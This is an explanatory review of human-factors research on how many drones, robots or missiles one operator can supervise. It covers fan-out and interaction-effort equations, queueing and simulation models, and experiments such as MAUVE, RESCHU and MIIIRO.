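Interaction time is the hardest quantity to measure, because most of it consists of thinking. Olsen and Wood divide it into four components:

- **Monitoring and selection:** the operator looks over all the vehicles and decides which one needs her next.
- **Context switching:** she recalls what that vehicle was doing and finds out what has gone wrong.
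- **Problem solving:** she decides what it should do.
- **Command expression:** she enters the instruction.

Only the last component reliably appears in the log, and in Olsen and Wood's experience it is a minor part of the total when there are several robots. An operator who takes six seconds to drag a waypoint may have spent another 20 seconds noticing the problem and choosing a route.

The first two components should grow with team size, since the operator has more vehicles to check and more situations to remember. An interaction time measured with two drones may therefore be too short for a team of ten. Software that picks the next vehicle can shorten selection, but Olsen and Goodrich warn that it may slow context switching, because the operator doesn't know why the software chose that vehicle.

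Olsen and Wood therefore rearranged their equation and calculated interaction time from the two quantities they could measure:

interaction effort = activity time ÷ fan-out

They called the result interaction effort because they did not claim it was an exact time. It is meant for comparing interfaces, and a lower value indicates a better one.

This makes the equation hard to test, because any measured values of fan-out and activity time will fit if interaction time is calculated from them. Olsen and Wood therefore gave people robots that differed in intelligence but had the same controls. If the equation holds and the controls determine interaction time, the calculated interaction time should be the same for every type of robot.

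### The robot races

The experiments used simulated ground robots in a maze with ten targets, and participants had to get a robot to touch every target as quickly as possible. The map was dark except where robots had already been. A small square marked each robot's goal, and participants commanded the robot by dragging its square to a new place.

Three types of robot differed in how they dealt with obstacles. The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bounce robot deflected off obstacles as long as it could get closer to the goal, but got trapped in dead ends. The plan robot could detect obstacles within a fixed distance and found the shortest way around them, so only larger dead ends trapped it.

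Eight people sat at identical workstations and raced one another for cash prizes. Each controlled 18 robots of the same type in each race. They ran two races with simple robots, three with bounce robots and three with plan robots, for a total of 64 runs. Obstacles covered 35 percent of the maze in this competition and 22 percent in a second. In a third, coverage was 35 percent again, but the screen resolution was cut from 1600 × 1200 to 800 × 600, so the maze no longer fitted on the screen and participants had to scroll.

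| Competition | Robot | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% obstacles | Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| | Bounce | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| | Plan | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |
| 22% obstacles | Simple | 4.99 | 1.84 | 2.88 |
| | Bounce | 11.36 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| | Plan | 24.18 | 9.09 | 2.69 |
| 35% obstacles, small screen | Simple | not reported | 1.12 | 4.48 |
| | Bounce | not reported | 2.47 | 3.47 |
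| | Plan | not reported | 3.97 | 3.63 |

With 35 percent obstacles, fan-out rose from 1.46 with simple robots to 5.11 with plan robots. With fewer obstacles, it reached 9.09. Interaction effort stayed near 3 in both competitions, and it did not differ significantly between robot types. However, each competition had only eight people, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, and in the second competition the highest value was about a quarter above the lowest.

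The small screen raised interaction effort by 46 percent for simple robots and by about 25 percent for the other two types. The measure therefore detected a plainly worse interface, which was the main use Olsen and Wood intended for it.

Apart from small effects at the start and end of a session, interaction effort is the average time between commands. Suppose a participant gives 200 commands in 600 seconds, or one every 3 seconds, and each command keeps a robot moving for 15 seconds on average. This adds up to 3,000 seconds of movement, so an average of five robots are moving at a time. Dividing 15 seconds by five robots gives an interaction effort of 3 seconds, the same as the time between commands.

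The first two competitions therefore show that people gave commands at roughly the same pace whichever robots they had. This was not certain in advance, because a more capable robot might have needed more thought per command. But pauses lengthen the time between commands just as difficult problems do, so interaction effort is a good estimate of interaction time only if the operator is busy throughout the session.

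### Where the equation failed

On the small screen, interaction effort was about the same for bounce and plan robots but significantly higher for simple ones, although all three had the same controls. Fan-out for the simple robots was only 1.12. Olsen and Wood noticed that participants in this condition mostly entered commands for one robot and did very little planning.

They ran a fourth competition to study this, changing the robots' speed while keeping the maze and the controls from the first. A faster robot reaches an obstacle sooner, so its activity time is shorter.

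| Robot | Speed | Activity time | Fan-out | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 7.21 | 2.54 | 3.05 |
| Simple | 6 | 3.51 | 1.21 | 3.09 |
| Simple | 9 | 3.26 | 0.89 | 3.67 |
| Bounce | 3 | 13.54 | 4.44 | 3.51 |
| Bounce | 6 | 9.60 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
| Bounce | 9 | 5.76 | 1.97 | 2.94 |
| Bounce | 12 | 4.42 | 1.82 | 2.51 |
| Bounce | 15 | 4.04 | 1.62 | 2.53 |

At the highest speed, participants could not keep even one simple robot moving all the time, and interaction effort rose to 3.67. Olsen and Wood concluded that the equation does not capture how the nature of the interaction changes when fan-out is very low.

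With bounce robots, interaction effort fell from 3.51 to about 2.5 as fan-out dropped. The four components predict this, since a person with fewer active robots spends less time monitoring and switching. But the simple equation requires interaction time to be a fixed property of the interface, and here it was not. The two trends run in opposite directions, so a researcher cannot tell from a low fan-out alone whether the calculated effort will be too high or too low.

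### What distorted the measurements

Olsen and Wood's early sessions often produced misleading figures. In some cases the robots had too little to do, which Olsen and Wood call task saturation. At first, all the robots started in the same corner. The ones in front blocked the way, and participants concentrated on those instead of bringing up others from behind. Crowding in the maze kept fan-out low, even though participants could have handled more robots. Spreading the robots around the edge solved this but made the search less realistic.

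Task saturation also occurred when the whole maze was visible from the start, because sending robots to known targets takes less work than searching for hidden ones. The researchers therefore used dark mazes for all the races. Even then, the number of active robots fell towards the end of a run as the work ran out. In a drone testbed, an operator with ten drones and three targets may look as if she can handle only three drones. The script should provide enough work for every drone, and researchers should check whether the number of active drones falls late in the session.

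Operators who stepped in early caused a different error. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by placing a robot at a random point, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These times were much longer than the neglect times in actual use. Video recordings showed that operators redirected robots they saw heading for a dead end. The operators also gave the robots short, easy goals because they did not trust them to get around obstacles.

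Measuring activity time avoids this error, because the clock stops when the operator gives a new command. The result then depends on how much she trusts the robot and on the robot's ability. The simulated robots never crashed. Olsen and Wood expected people to trust real robots less and so interrupt them sooner.

**Unmotivated participants** also lowered the figures. The first participants worked alone for a fixed payment, and some put in little effort. Recordings suggested that these participants could easily have handled more robots. Fan-out was much higher and more uniform after the researchers introduced races with prizes for the top three. Estimates from unmotivated participants may therefore reflect the payment scheme more than the interface.

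### Using the estimate for another team size

An estimate would be most useful if researchers could measure a small team and predict how many vehicles a larger one should have. Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, tested this with twelve people who used teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots to collect objects from a maze. Participants performed best with between four and six robots. Estimates from both the count of active robots and the neglect-time equation rose with the size of the team measured, so those from the two-robot sessions were much too low.

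Interaction time differed by only 2.34 seconds between the smallest and largest teams, although this measure left out the time people took to choose a robot. Neglect time changed a great deal. People with two robots had time to spare and kept adjusting their routes, which shortened the neglect periods. People with larger teams left the robots alone for longer and sent them deeper into the maze. The eight-robot sessions gave reasonable estimates by both methods, so researchers should measure neglect time with a team large enough to keep the operator busy. Adding wait times to the equation made the estimates more consistent, but they were still too low.

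Recent drone research still uses the activity-time form. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) calculated a fan-out of 10.6 for an operator supervising building inspections through a mixed-reality headset. They treated this as an upper bound because radio delays and position errors in real flights would lengthen interactions and shorten activity times. They considered five to ten drones a more practical range.

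The same arithmetic can estimate how busy an operator would be with a team of a given size. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a paper on robots that learn manual tasks, reports that one robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of work with a test tube. Ten such robots would keep an operator busy about 31 percent of the time, and dividing 1,365 by 42 suggests she could handle 32. The paper cautions that these averages don't limit how many alerts can occur at once or how long a robot may wait. If two robots stop at the same moment, one has to wait while she helps the other, even if she is free for most of the session.

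## Correcting the estimate for vehicles that wait

The basic fan-out equation leaves out the time that vehicles spend waiting for the operator. In the running example, she supervises five drones, each with a neglect time of 120 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds. The five interactions take up all her time, so she can keep up only if one drone needs her attention every 30 seconds. If two need it at once, one must wait, and she has no spare time later to catch up.

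Nehme identifies four assumptions that make the equation too optimistic: vehicles need help one at a time and get it immediately, the operator is never idle while a vehicle needs help, she always turns to the right vehicle, and average times are enough to describe a session.

Relying on averages makes a large difference even if the operator notices every problem. Suppose the neglect and interaction times still average 120 and 30 seconds but vary at random, with many short times and a few long ones. A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, then gives an average wait of 37 seconds per request. No drone needs the operator about 20 percent of the time, but drones still have to wait when several need her at once.

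### Three sources of waiting

Cummings and Mitchell trace waiting to three sources. A drone may wait in a queue while the operator helps another. It may wait because she has lost situation awareness and doesn't know that it needs attention. It also waits during the interaction itself, until she has found a solution and sent it.

In the sample log of drone 2 in the threat area, the 20 seconds from selecting the drone to sending its new route count as interaction wait. The 50 seconds before that count as queue wait if the operator was busy with drone 4, and as lost-awareness wait if she had overlooked the danger.

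Queue waits should shrink when each interaction gets shorter. Lost-awareness waits, which can last from a few seconds to several minutes, are harder to reduce because an operator can overlook a drone both when she has too much to do and when she has so little to do that her mind wanders.

### The revised equation

Cummings and Mitchell add the wait to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + wait time) + 1

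Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so the added term covers only queues and lost awareness. If each drone in the example waits 30 seconds per request, the estimate falls from five drones to three:

120 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 3

The wait has to be an average per request, like the other two times. Cummings and Mitchell define it as the sum of the separate waits but do not specify a period. A researcher who has logged 1,200 seconds of waiting over 40 requests should enter 30 seconds, not 1,200.

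The equation treats a drone's wait as if it used up the operator's time. This is reasonable when she is idle because she has overlooked the drone. But when a drone waits in a queue, she is helping another one, and the equation already counts that help as interaction time. The equation therefore counts the same time twice, which can make the revised estimate too low.

### The MAUVE experiment

Cummings and Mitchell measured the waits in MAUVE. Their twelve participants were 20 to 42 years old. Nine were active-duty officers or in officer training, and nine had flown aircraft, averaging 120 hours. None had operated drones in service. Participants earned $10 an hour, and the best performer won a $50 prize.

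Three people used each of the four decision aids. Everyone flew two 30-minute sessions, a quieter one with 7 surprises and a busier one with 13.

| Aid | Name in the experiment | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Manual | Lists arrival times, strike times and the next expected action |
| Timeline | Passive | Shows the same schedule as coloured bars |
| Recommending aid | Active | Adds warnings of busy periods and suggests schedule changes |
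| Veto aid | Superactive | Adds automatic arming and firing to the timeline, with 30 seconds for a veto |

The recommending aid searches the schedule for moments when several drones will need the operator to arm, fire or check bomb damage. It highlights these moments, dims the rest of the timeline and suggests a change, such as delaying one strike. The operator can accept the suggestion, make a different change or just acknowledge the warning. Because the software solves one conflict at a time, its solution sometimes creates another conflict later in the schedule.

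The researchers expected interaction and queue waits to fall as the automation did more of the work. They expected lost-awareness waits to be longest with the table and shortest with the timeline and the recommending aid, which kept operators involved without making them search columns of times.

They used the timing of mouse clicks and of changes on the screen to separate the three kinds of wait:

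| Wait | What counted | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Time from selecting a drone in trouble to sending it a solution | 81.5 s | 57.6 s |
| Queue | Time a drone waited while the operator helped another, if she then went straight to it | 35.0 s | 43.4 s |
| Lost awareness | Time when a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing | 263.7 s | 239.7 s |

Cummings and Mitchell don't specify whether the means are totals for a session or averages for single waits. Totals seem more likely, because an average of 263.7 seconds for a single wait would mean operators typically overlooked a drone for more than four minutes. If the means are totals, lost awareness took up about 15 percent of a 30-minute session. The standard deviations are large, so the waits differed widely between sessions.

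Lost-awareness waits typically began when an operator forgot to arm and fire, leaving a drone circling over its target, or failed to redirect a drone that was flying into a threat area. These waits made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one.

Interaction waits were shorter with the recommending and veto aids than with the table and the timeline. The number of events did not significantly affect interaction waits. Queue and lost-awareness waits were longer in the busier session, although lost-awareness waits did not change significantly for people with the table. The choice of aid did not significantly affect lost-awareness waits overall.

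The researchers then calculated capacity for the busier session with both equations. Including the waits lowered the estimate by 36 percent with the veto aid and by as much as 67 percent with the other aids. In the running example, a 36 percent reduction would lower the estimate from 5 drones to 3.2, which corresponds to a wait of about 25 seconds per request. A 67 percent reduction would lower it to 1.7, which corresponds to a wait of about 155 seconds, longer than the drone's neglect time.

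### Why recommendations made things worse

In the busier session, people with the recommending aid had significantly longer queue and lost-awareness waits than people with the veto aid, although the recommending aid should have spread the work out. Their queue waits were as long as those of people with the table. Most of their queueing came from a few large queues late in the session, when several difficult changes of plan fell close together.

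Cummings and Mitchell found that these operators spent their free moments trying to remove busy periods the software had predicted. They kept asking headquarters for later strike times. Each change could shift a drone's arrival at all its later targets, so the operators had more of the schedule to repair. While they worked on the future schedule, they lost track of what the drones were currently doing.

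Mitchell and colleagues attribute this to showing operators the whole schedule. Operators tried to find the best plan for all four drones at once instead of fixing problems in the next few minutes, and were overwhelmed. The veto aid gave the best results on several measures, but operators who used it destroyed more friendly targets. A short wait is therefore not enough to show that an aid works well.

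Only three people used each aid, so one or two who became absorbed in the schedule could have produced much of the difference. The explanation is plausible because it fits what the operators did, but the experiment cannot show how common the problem would be among other users.

### What the experiment did not test

Adding waiting time to the denominator always lowers the capacity estimate. The reductions of 36 to 67 percent therefore reflect how long the drones waited and do not show that the revised equation gives the right capacity. To test that, the researchers would have needed to vary the number of drones and find where performance stopped improving, but every participant had four.

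The size of the team also affects the wait. The same queueing formula, with neglect and interaction times that average 120 and 30 seconds, gives these results:

| Drones in the measured team | Average queue wait | Revised fan-out estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 s | 3.7 |
| 4 | 24 s | 3.2 |
| 5 | 37 s | 2.8 |

The drones and the operator's skill are the same in each row, but the estimate falls by almost one drone as the measured team grows from three to five.

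MAUVE's log does not always show why a drone waited. *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) defines a queue wait as one in which the operator knows about the problem but has to deal with something else first. The log shows whether she was busy but not whether she knew about the problem. Suppose she finishes with drone 4, turns to drone 2 for a routine check and only then sees that it is under fire. The log counts drone 2's wait as a queue wait, although she had not noticed the danger while she was busy with drone 4. If she instead notices the danger and spends 20 seconds thinking about how to rescue drone 2 before selecting it, the log counts those seconds as lost awareness.

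Crandall and Cummings's maze experiment is a better test. Performance peaked at four to six robots, and the revised equation's estimates were consistent across team sizes but too low. They were consistent because longer neglect times in larger teams roughly offset longer waits. Cummings and Mitchell had offered the equation only as an upper limit on capacity, but people in this experiment did best with more robots than that limit allowed. The estimates may be low partly because the equation counts queue waits twice.

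Nehme considers the revised equation useful only for rough early estimates of staffing. It gives one number without showing what happens with more or fewer drones. A commander might accept a 20-second wait for a photograph but not for a drone under fire, and would need to know how each kind of wait grows as the number of drones increases.

### Simulating the queue

Nehme's alternative is a discrete-event simulation, a program that jumps from one event to the next and tracks which vehicles are waiting. It draws the time of each event from the range of measured times instead of relying on averages alone. Researchers run it thousands of times to find the typical result and how much the results vary.

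For example, when the operator finishes with drone 2, the program might draw 110 seconds as the time until that drone next needs her. After those 110 seconds, the request joins the queue. She is busy with drone 4, so drone 2 waits 15 seconds until she is free. The program then draws 25 seconds for the interaction, and after that it draws a new time until the next request.

The model needs several kinds of information:

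- **Arrivals:** how often events occur. A new threat area appears regardless of what the operator is doing, but a drone with an unanswered request to check a picture cannot send another until she has dealt with the first. A slow operator may therefore receive fewer requests. She also creates events herself when she changes a route that was already working.
- **Service times:** how long she takes over each kind of request, including the time to recall the vehicle's situation and decide what to do.
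- **Attention strategy:** which request she takes next. She may take the oldest or the most important, but in Nehme's model she never abandons a request once she has started on it.

How an operator chooses which vehicle to serve next can matter as much as how fast the operator works. Nehme cites a study by Mau and Dolan in which vehicles waited much less under well-designed priority rules than under a first-come, first-served rule. The choice matters more in mixed teams, because a short job can get stuck behind a long one.

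### Adding workload to the model

An ordinary queueing model leaves out waits caused by lost awareness, because it assumes the operator notices every request at once. Nehme added these waits by linking their length to the operator's utilisation. Birsen Donmez, a colleague at MIT, helped develop this part, and Cummings supervised the thesis.

The delay before the operator notices that a drone needs help follows a U-shaped curve against utilisation. It is shortest at some middle level and grows towards both ends, because a bored operator and an overloaded one can both overlook a drone. Researchers set the shortest delay, the utilisation at which it occurs, the width of the curve's flat bottom and the height of its ends. If a drone needs help at 120 seconds and the curve gives a 20-second delay at the operator's current utilisation, the request joins the queue at 140 seconds. The program recalculates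 utilisation during the session, so a burst of work can make the operator slower to notice the next problem.

Nehme based the curve on the Yerkes-Dodson law, the claim that people perform best at a medium level of arousal. He used utilisation as a stand-in for arousal and performance as a stand-in for situation awareness. This argument is loose because a person can be busy without being aroused, and can perform well for a while without understanding the situation. The curve therefore needs evidence from operators supervising vehicles, and its shape may differ between interfaces.

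### How far Nehme's predictions missed

Nehme collected data from 74 people who used the online testbed RESCHU for ten minutes each. They avoided threat areas, sent vehicles to new destinations and searched simulated video for objects. Everyone had five vehicles, but the teams differed:

- 26 people had five medium-altitude drones.
- 25 people had three of these drones and two slower underwater vehicles.
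- 23 people had two of the drones, two underwater vehicles and a high-altitude drone that needed only a click when it arrived.

Nehme first gave the model the arrival and service times measured with each team and ran it 5,000 times. The model's results for score, utilisation and average wait before a video search all fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals of the observed averages. This shows that the parts of the model fit together, but it is weak evidence that the model can predict, because the input times came from the same sessions the model was reproducing.

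For a harder test, he used data from the second team to predict the results of the other two. The predictions for the five identical drones fell within the confidence intervals. For the team with the high-altitude drone, the model overestimated the score and underestimated utilisation. People in that group took 27.6 seconds over a video search, against 24.4 in the second group, perhaps because they had more time.

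The predicted wait for that team was accurate, but only because two errors cancelled out. The service times were too short, which should have made the predicted waits too short, but the model also had operators change routes before they searched video, as many people in the second group had done, and this made the waits longer. An accurate prediction of one quantity can hide mistakes elsewhere, so researchers should check several quantities.

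The model's waits and scores also varied less between operators than those in the data, because every simulated operator used the same attention strategy and had the same average delay at a given utilisation. To predict how the slowest tenth of operators will cope, a planner needs a model in which strategy and delay differ from one operator to the next.

Errors in service times affected the results more than errors in arrival times, so service times are the first thing to measure carefully. Waiting times were the most sensitive result. As Nehme added simulated vehicles, the operator's utilisation came close to 100 percent at about nine vehicles. He warned against treating this as a general limit, since the limit depends on RESCHU's tasks and on how busy an operator can safely be.

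The most informative test of the workload curve used data from an earlier ground-robot experiment. When software helped choose the robots' destinations, the model reproduced the scores for teams of two, four, six and eight. Without that software, it underestimated utilisation by about two standard deviations for two-robot teams and 0.8 for four-robot teams, but it was more accurate for teams of six and eight.

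Nehme suspected that the curve's delay at low utilisation was too long. His simulated operators became slow to notice problems when they had little to do, whereas the real operators kept busy by adjusting routes unnecessarily. The low-utilisation half of the curve may still hold for long, quiet missions, but these sessions lasted only eight minutes and operators were rarely bored.

### Predicting a team's score

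Crandall and Cummings began with the same problem but wanted to predict how well the whole team would do. In their twelve-person study, the score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still in the maze when time ran out. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a named city on a map of the United States. This task stood in for identifying something in a picture.

Teams of six and eight robots collected only about three more objects than teams of two, although they reached objects deeper in the maze. They also lost more robots, because operators misjudged how far the robots could travel in the time left or had too many in the maze near the end. Crandall and Cummings compared each choice of robot with the best choice according to a simulation, and found that operators chose well less often as the team grew.

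The researchers measured how robots progressed during an interaction and when left alone, and how the operator divided her attention, then used the measurements from one team size to simulate the others. The simulated scores followed the observed trend but slightly underestimated performance. They were least accurate when the measured and simulated team sizes were far apart, especially when the measurements came from teams of two robots. People with two robots intervened more often and chose between fewer alternatives, so their behaviour did not reliably predict what they would do with eight.

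A later version of the model aimed to predict the effect of a new design before anyone had built it. Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, divided the behaviour of the team into four parts:

1. How a vehicle's situation changes while the operator helps it.
2. How it changes while she ignores it.
3. How long she takes to choose the next vehicle.
4. Which vehicle she chooses.

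They described a vehicle's situation with 22 categories, such as waiting for a destination, carrying an object along a known route or needing help with a pickup. To simulate the operator's next choice, the program searched for recorded moments when the vehicles were in similar situations and about the same amount of time remained. The more closely a recorded moment matched the simulated one, the more likely the program was to copy what the real operator had done.

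Sixty-four people took part, sixteen with each of four designs, and everyone supervised teams of two, four, six and eight vehicles. The researchers built the model using data from the people who had no decision support, then used it to predict the results for the other designs.

One design suggested two cities on the map and was right about 70 to 75 percent of the time. In a separate trial, these suggestions saved about five seconds per search, so the researchers shortened the searches in their recorded data to match. In another design, an idle vehicle chose its own destination and left after 15 seconds unless the operator objected. To represent this design, they replaced the long idle periods in the data with recordings of vehicles that had just received a destination. The last design combined both changes.

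The model predicted two measures, objects collected and vehicles lost, for each of the three designs at four team sizes. Of these 24 predictions, 22 fell within the 95 percent confidence intervals. One of the two misses was a prediction that two-vehicle teams would lose fewer vehicles when the vehicles chose their own destinations, but they lost more. Crandall and colleagues suggested that operators may have trusted the automation too much, though they had no evidence for this, and the increase was not statistically significant. In the other miss, the model overestimated how many objects four-vehicle teams would collect with the combined design.

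These results are good, but they were easier to achieve than one might think from the count. A confidence interval based on sixteen people can be wide, so a prediction can fall inside it and still be some way off. For the city suggestions, the researchers also corrected the predictions by the model's error on the original design. The results for the combined design are more revealing, because the model predicted too many objects and too few losses at every team size. Adding the separate benefits of the two aids overstated the benefit of combining them.

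### When a change of design alters the operator

The model did worse when the software chose which vehicle the operator should help next. In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, the final report of the same project, Crandall and Cummings (2008) used the simulation to search for the best order of priorities in each minute of an eight-minute mission. With 24 possible orders per minute, there were about 110 billion combinations. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the better solutions.

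Under the recommended strategy, fewer vehicles entered the maze in the last three minutes, when people had tended to send too many. Twelve new participants then tried three versions of the interface with eight vehicles. In one they chose the vehicles themselves, in another the software highlighted its recommendations, and in the third the software selected the next vehicle.

For the third version, the model predicted significantly more objects than people collected. It also predicted more than twice as many lost vehicles as the researchers observed, though losses varied so much that this prediction was just inside the confidence interval. People took about 1.6 seconds longer per interaction than in the earlier data. They had not chosen the vehicle themselves, so they apparently needed more time to work out why it needed attention. After seeing these results, the researchers put the longer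 times into the model, and both predictions then fell well within the intervals.

The recommended strategy did no better than people's own. Average scores were slightly higher when people made the final choice, with or without highlighting, but the differences were well within what chance could produce. The strategy was also best only for the old set-up and within the simplified set of priorities the program searched. Before the new experiment, a computer upgrade changed the sensitivity of the mouse's scroll wheel, which made finding cities much faster. The researchers updated the model's search times before comparing its predictions with the results, but they had worked out the strategy using the slower times.

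Anyone using such a model to compare designs should first measure interaction times in a short trial of each new interface. For the city suggestions, the researchers measured the time saving in advance, and all eight predictions fell within the confidence intervals. A similar trial of the version that selected the next vehicle could have revealed the extra 1.6 seconds before the main experiment.

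## Varying the number of vehicles: what the experiments found

Experimenters can measure an operator's capacity by adding vehicles until performance stops improving. This requires no assumptions about neglect times or queues, but the result applies only to the vehicles, tasks and pace of events tested. Published results range from one vehicle to more than a hundred, mainly because the operators were doing very different jobs.

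### Choosing the fleet sizes

A calculated capacity is a good starting point for choosing which fleet sizes to test. If the equation gives five drones, researchers might test three, five, seven and nine to see whether performance keeps rising, levels off or falls. Comparing only two sizes can show that one is harder, but it can't locate the limit. Each participant should fly with every fleet size because people differ widely in skill, and the order should vary between participants so that practice doesn't favour one size.

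Researchers also have to decide whether the total work grows with the fleet. Suppose each event takes the operator 10 seconds:

| Drones | Events per drone | Events per minute in total | Work per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | One a minute | 4 | 40 s |
| 8 | One every two minutes | 4 | 40 s |
| 8 | One a minute | 8 | 80 s |

Four drones with one event each per minute and eight drones with one event each every two minutes both produce four events per minute. If operators do worse with eight drones at that rate, the cause is the larger fleet itself, not the number of events. If each of the eight drones has one event per minute, the operator has 80 seconds of work every 60 seconds, at 10 seconds per event, and would fall behind even if watching the extra drones took no effort.

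An experiment that compares only the first and last rows can't separate these two causes. That comparison may still be the right one for a staffing decision, because a real drone doesn't need less help when its operator supervises more drones. Running all three conditions separates the causes and still provides the staffing comparison.

### Deciding what counts as failure

The limit also depends on the standard for coping, so researchers should set it before they see the data. These invented results show how much the choice can matter:

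| Drones | Targets found | Threats dealt with in time | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 98% | 50% |
| 6 | 27 | 93% | 68% |
| 8 | 30 | 84% | 80% |
| 10 | 29 | 70% | 88% |

The number of drones that counts as an operator's capacity depends on what the commander wants. A commander who wants as many targets as possible would choose eight, one who wants operators busy for no more than 70 percent of the session would choose six, and one who insists on dealing with 95 percent of threats in time would choose four.

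A good report gives the full results for each fleet size and the losses that an average can hide, such as drones flown into danger or left circling until they ran out of fuel.

### From one drone to two

Adding a second drone can hurt performance if the operator still has to fly. Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) tested this in *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, with 24 pilots in the University of Illinois simulator. Each pilot flew missions with one drone and with two. For each drone, the pilot had to visit ten assigned targets and report on them, search the ground below the route for other targets, and watch the gauges for system failures. When pilots found something, they put the drone into a circle and zoomed in with the camera.

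Performance on all three tasks was worse with two drones, though the size of the loss varied. An autopilot that followed the route reduced the loss, as did presenting some of the information as sound, including alerts about system failures.

In *Mission Control of Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Dixon, Wickens and Chang (2005) reported a similar comparison with 36 licensed pilots, who worked with either no help, an audible alert for system failures, or an autopilot. Both aids improved mission completion. The alert also helped pilots monitor the gauges, and the autopilot helped them fly and find targets on the ground.

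Neither experiment establishes two as a limit, because nobody flew three.

The findings on sound alerts are also relevant to the fan-out equation, which assumes that the operator deals with one thing at a time. Wickens and colleagues found that pilots could do much of the work of handling audible failure alerts while doing their visual tasks. They compared their data with three theories: that people do one task at a time, that all tasks draw on one pool of mental effort, and that different kinds of task draw on partly separate pools. Each theory explained some of the results. A queueing model in which the operator handles tasks one at a time may therefore underestimate capacity when some tasks use hearing and others use sight.

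### Three drones against five

Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre (2004), in *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles*, used MIIIRO, the US Air Force testbed in which the drones fly themselves. An earlier MIIIRO experiment had found no significant difference between two drones and four from fleet size alone, so they compared three with five. The 24 participants, all Air Force Academy cadets, had to perform every task perfectly in practice before each completed one eight-minute session with each fleet.

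The cadets had five tasks, in this order of priority:

1. Identify unknown aircraft by clicking on them and typing a code.
2. Accept or reject the route changes that the software proposed.
3. Pick out enemy tanks in the drones' pictures.
4. Respond within ten seconds when a status light turned yellow.
5. Count certain symbols on the map and recall the totals afterwards.

| Measure | Three drones | Five drones |
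|---|---|---|
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Time to decide on a route change | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Enemy targets correctly identified | 92% | 92% |
| Status-light tasks completed | 91% | 71% |
| Workload rating (higher is worse) | 4.2 | 7.0 |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for enemy targets. The cadets also rated their own situation awareness and performance lower with five drones.

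Whether the cadets coped with five drones depends on the measure. Judged by target counts alone, their performance did not decline. Accuracy fell most on the status-light task, which was easy to neglect because it had a deadline and a low priority. But delays also increased on the two most important tasks, so the cadets didn't fully protect these by giving up the less important ones.

Nelson and colleagues don't report how many events occurred in each session. Five drones may have produced more pictures and route changes than three, in which case part of the difference came from the event rate. The sessions also contained no emergencies, and the researchers suspected that a fire or a missile hit on one drone might justify giving each supervisor only two or three drones.

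### Fifteen drones to monitor, three to use

A series of Israeli studies shows how much the number of vehicles one operator can supervise can vary, even within one laboratory. In *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016) studied experienced military operators in a simulated control room. They first asked how many drones one person could monitor for technical faults without also running the drones' missions.

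At the start, five operators each checked five drones by comparing 13 readings per drone with a paper list. Checking one drone took about five minutes, so a full round took about 25 minutes. Finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The operators couldn't imagine adding a sixth drone.

The researchers then changed the display in steps. When the software marked abnormal readings and showed all the drones at once, operators detected most faults in about five seconds and did equally well with ten drones. Grouping the readings into four categories let operators supervise more drones, but they felt they were losing control at the 17th. With a single status icon per drone on the map, they managed 15 to 17 drones.

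A further change added graphs of each reading over time, which cut the search for a fault's source to less than five minutes in most cases. Operators then spent more of their attention on diagnosis and managed fewer drones, about ten. The better display led them to do more of the job, so the lower count didn't mean the design was worse.

The same five people took part in every version, at least a month apart, and always used the improved displays later, so practice may explain some of the gain. The improvement from minutes to seconds is probably too large for practice alone to explain, but the exact figure of 15 is less certain.

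Porat and colleagues then asked ten operators to use the drones' cameras. With two drones following the same vehicle, operators kept it locked in view 42 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent with one drone. The second drone positioned itself relative to the first, and the operator controlled only one camera at a time, so adding the drone did not double the number of things to control.

Most of the operators failed when they had three drones and three separate jobs: guarding a building, following a suspicious vehicle and scanning a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended.

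A single operator could manage three drones when the task was to watch one building and follow suspicious vehicles that left it, using tools such as automatic camera patterns. The single operator missed 3 percent of the vehicles leaving, while a team of three operators without those tools missed 1 percent. The single operator made fewer duplicate reports than the team because nobody else was watching. With four drones, single operators felt lost, and some ignored one of the video feeds. The researchers concluded that one person could monitor about 15 drones but control the missions of no more than three.

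### Redirecting missiles in flight

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles*, Cummings and Guerlain (2007) tested larger fleets than most drone experiments. They had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles already in flight. The missiles flew themselves, and the operator reassigned them when urgent new targets appeared and handled secondary tasks at the same time.

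With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and had poorer situation awareness. Porat and colleagues cite the study as evidence that one operator can supervise up to 12 vehicles. The experiment tested no number between 12 and 16, so the limit could lie anywhere in that range.

Cummings and Guerlain also found that performance declined once operators were busy more than about 70 percent of the time, which supports the ceiling that other researchers had taken from older work. This ceiling may apply to other tasks better than the figure of 12 missiles does, because a missile needs no fuel check, camera work or return flight. An operator who can redirect 12 missiles may be busy 70 percent of the time with far fewer drones.

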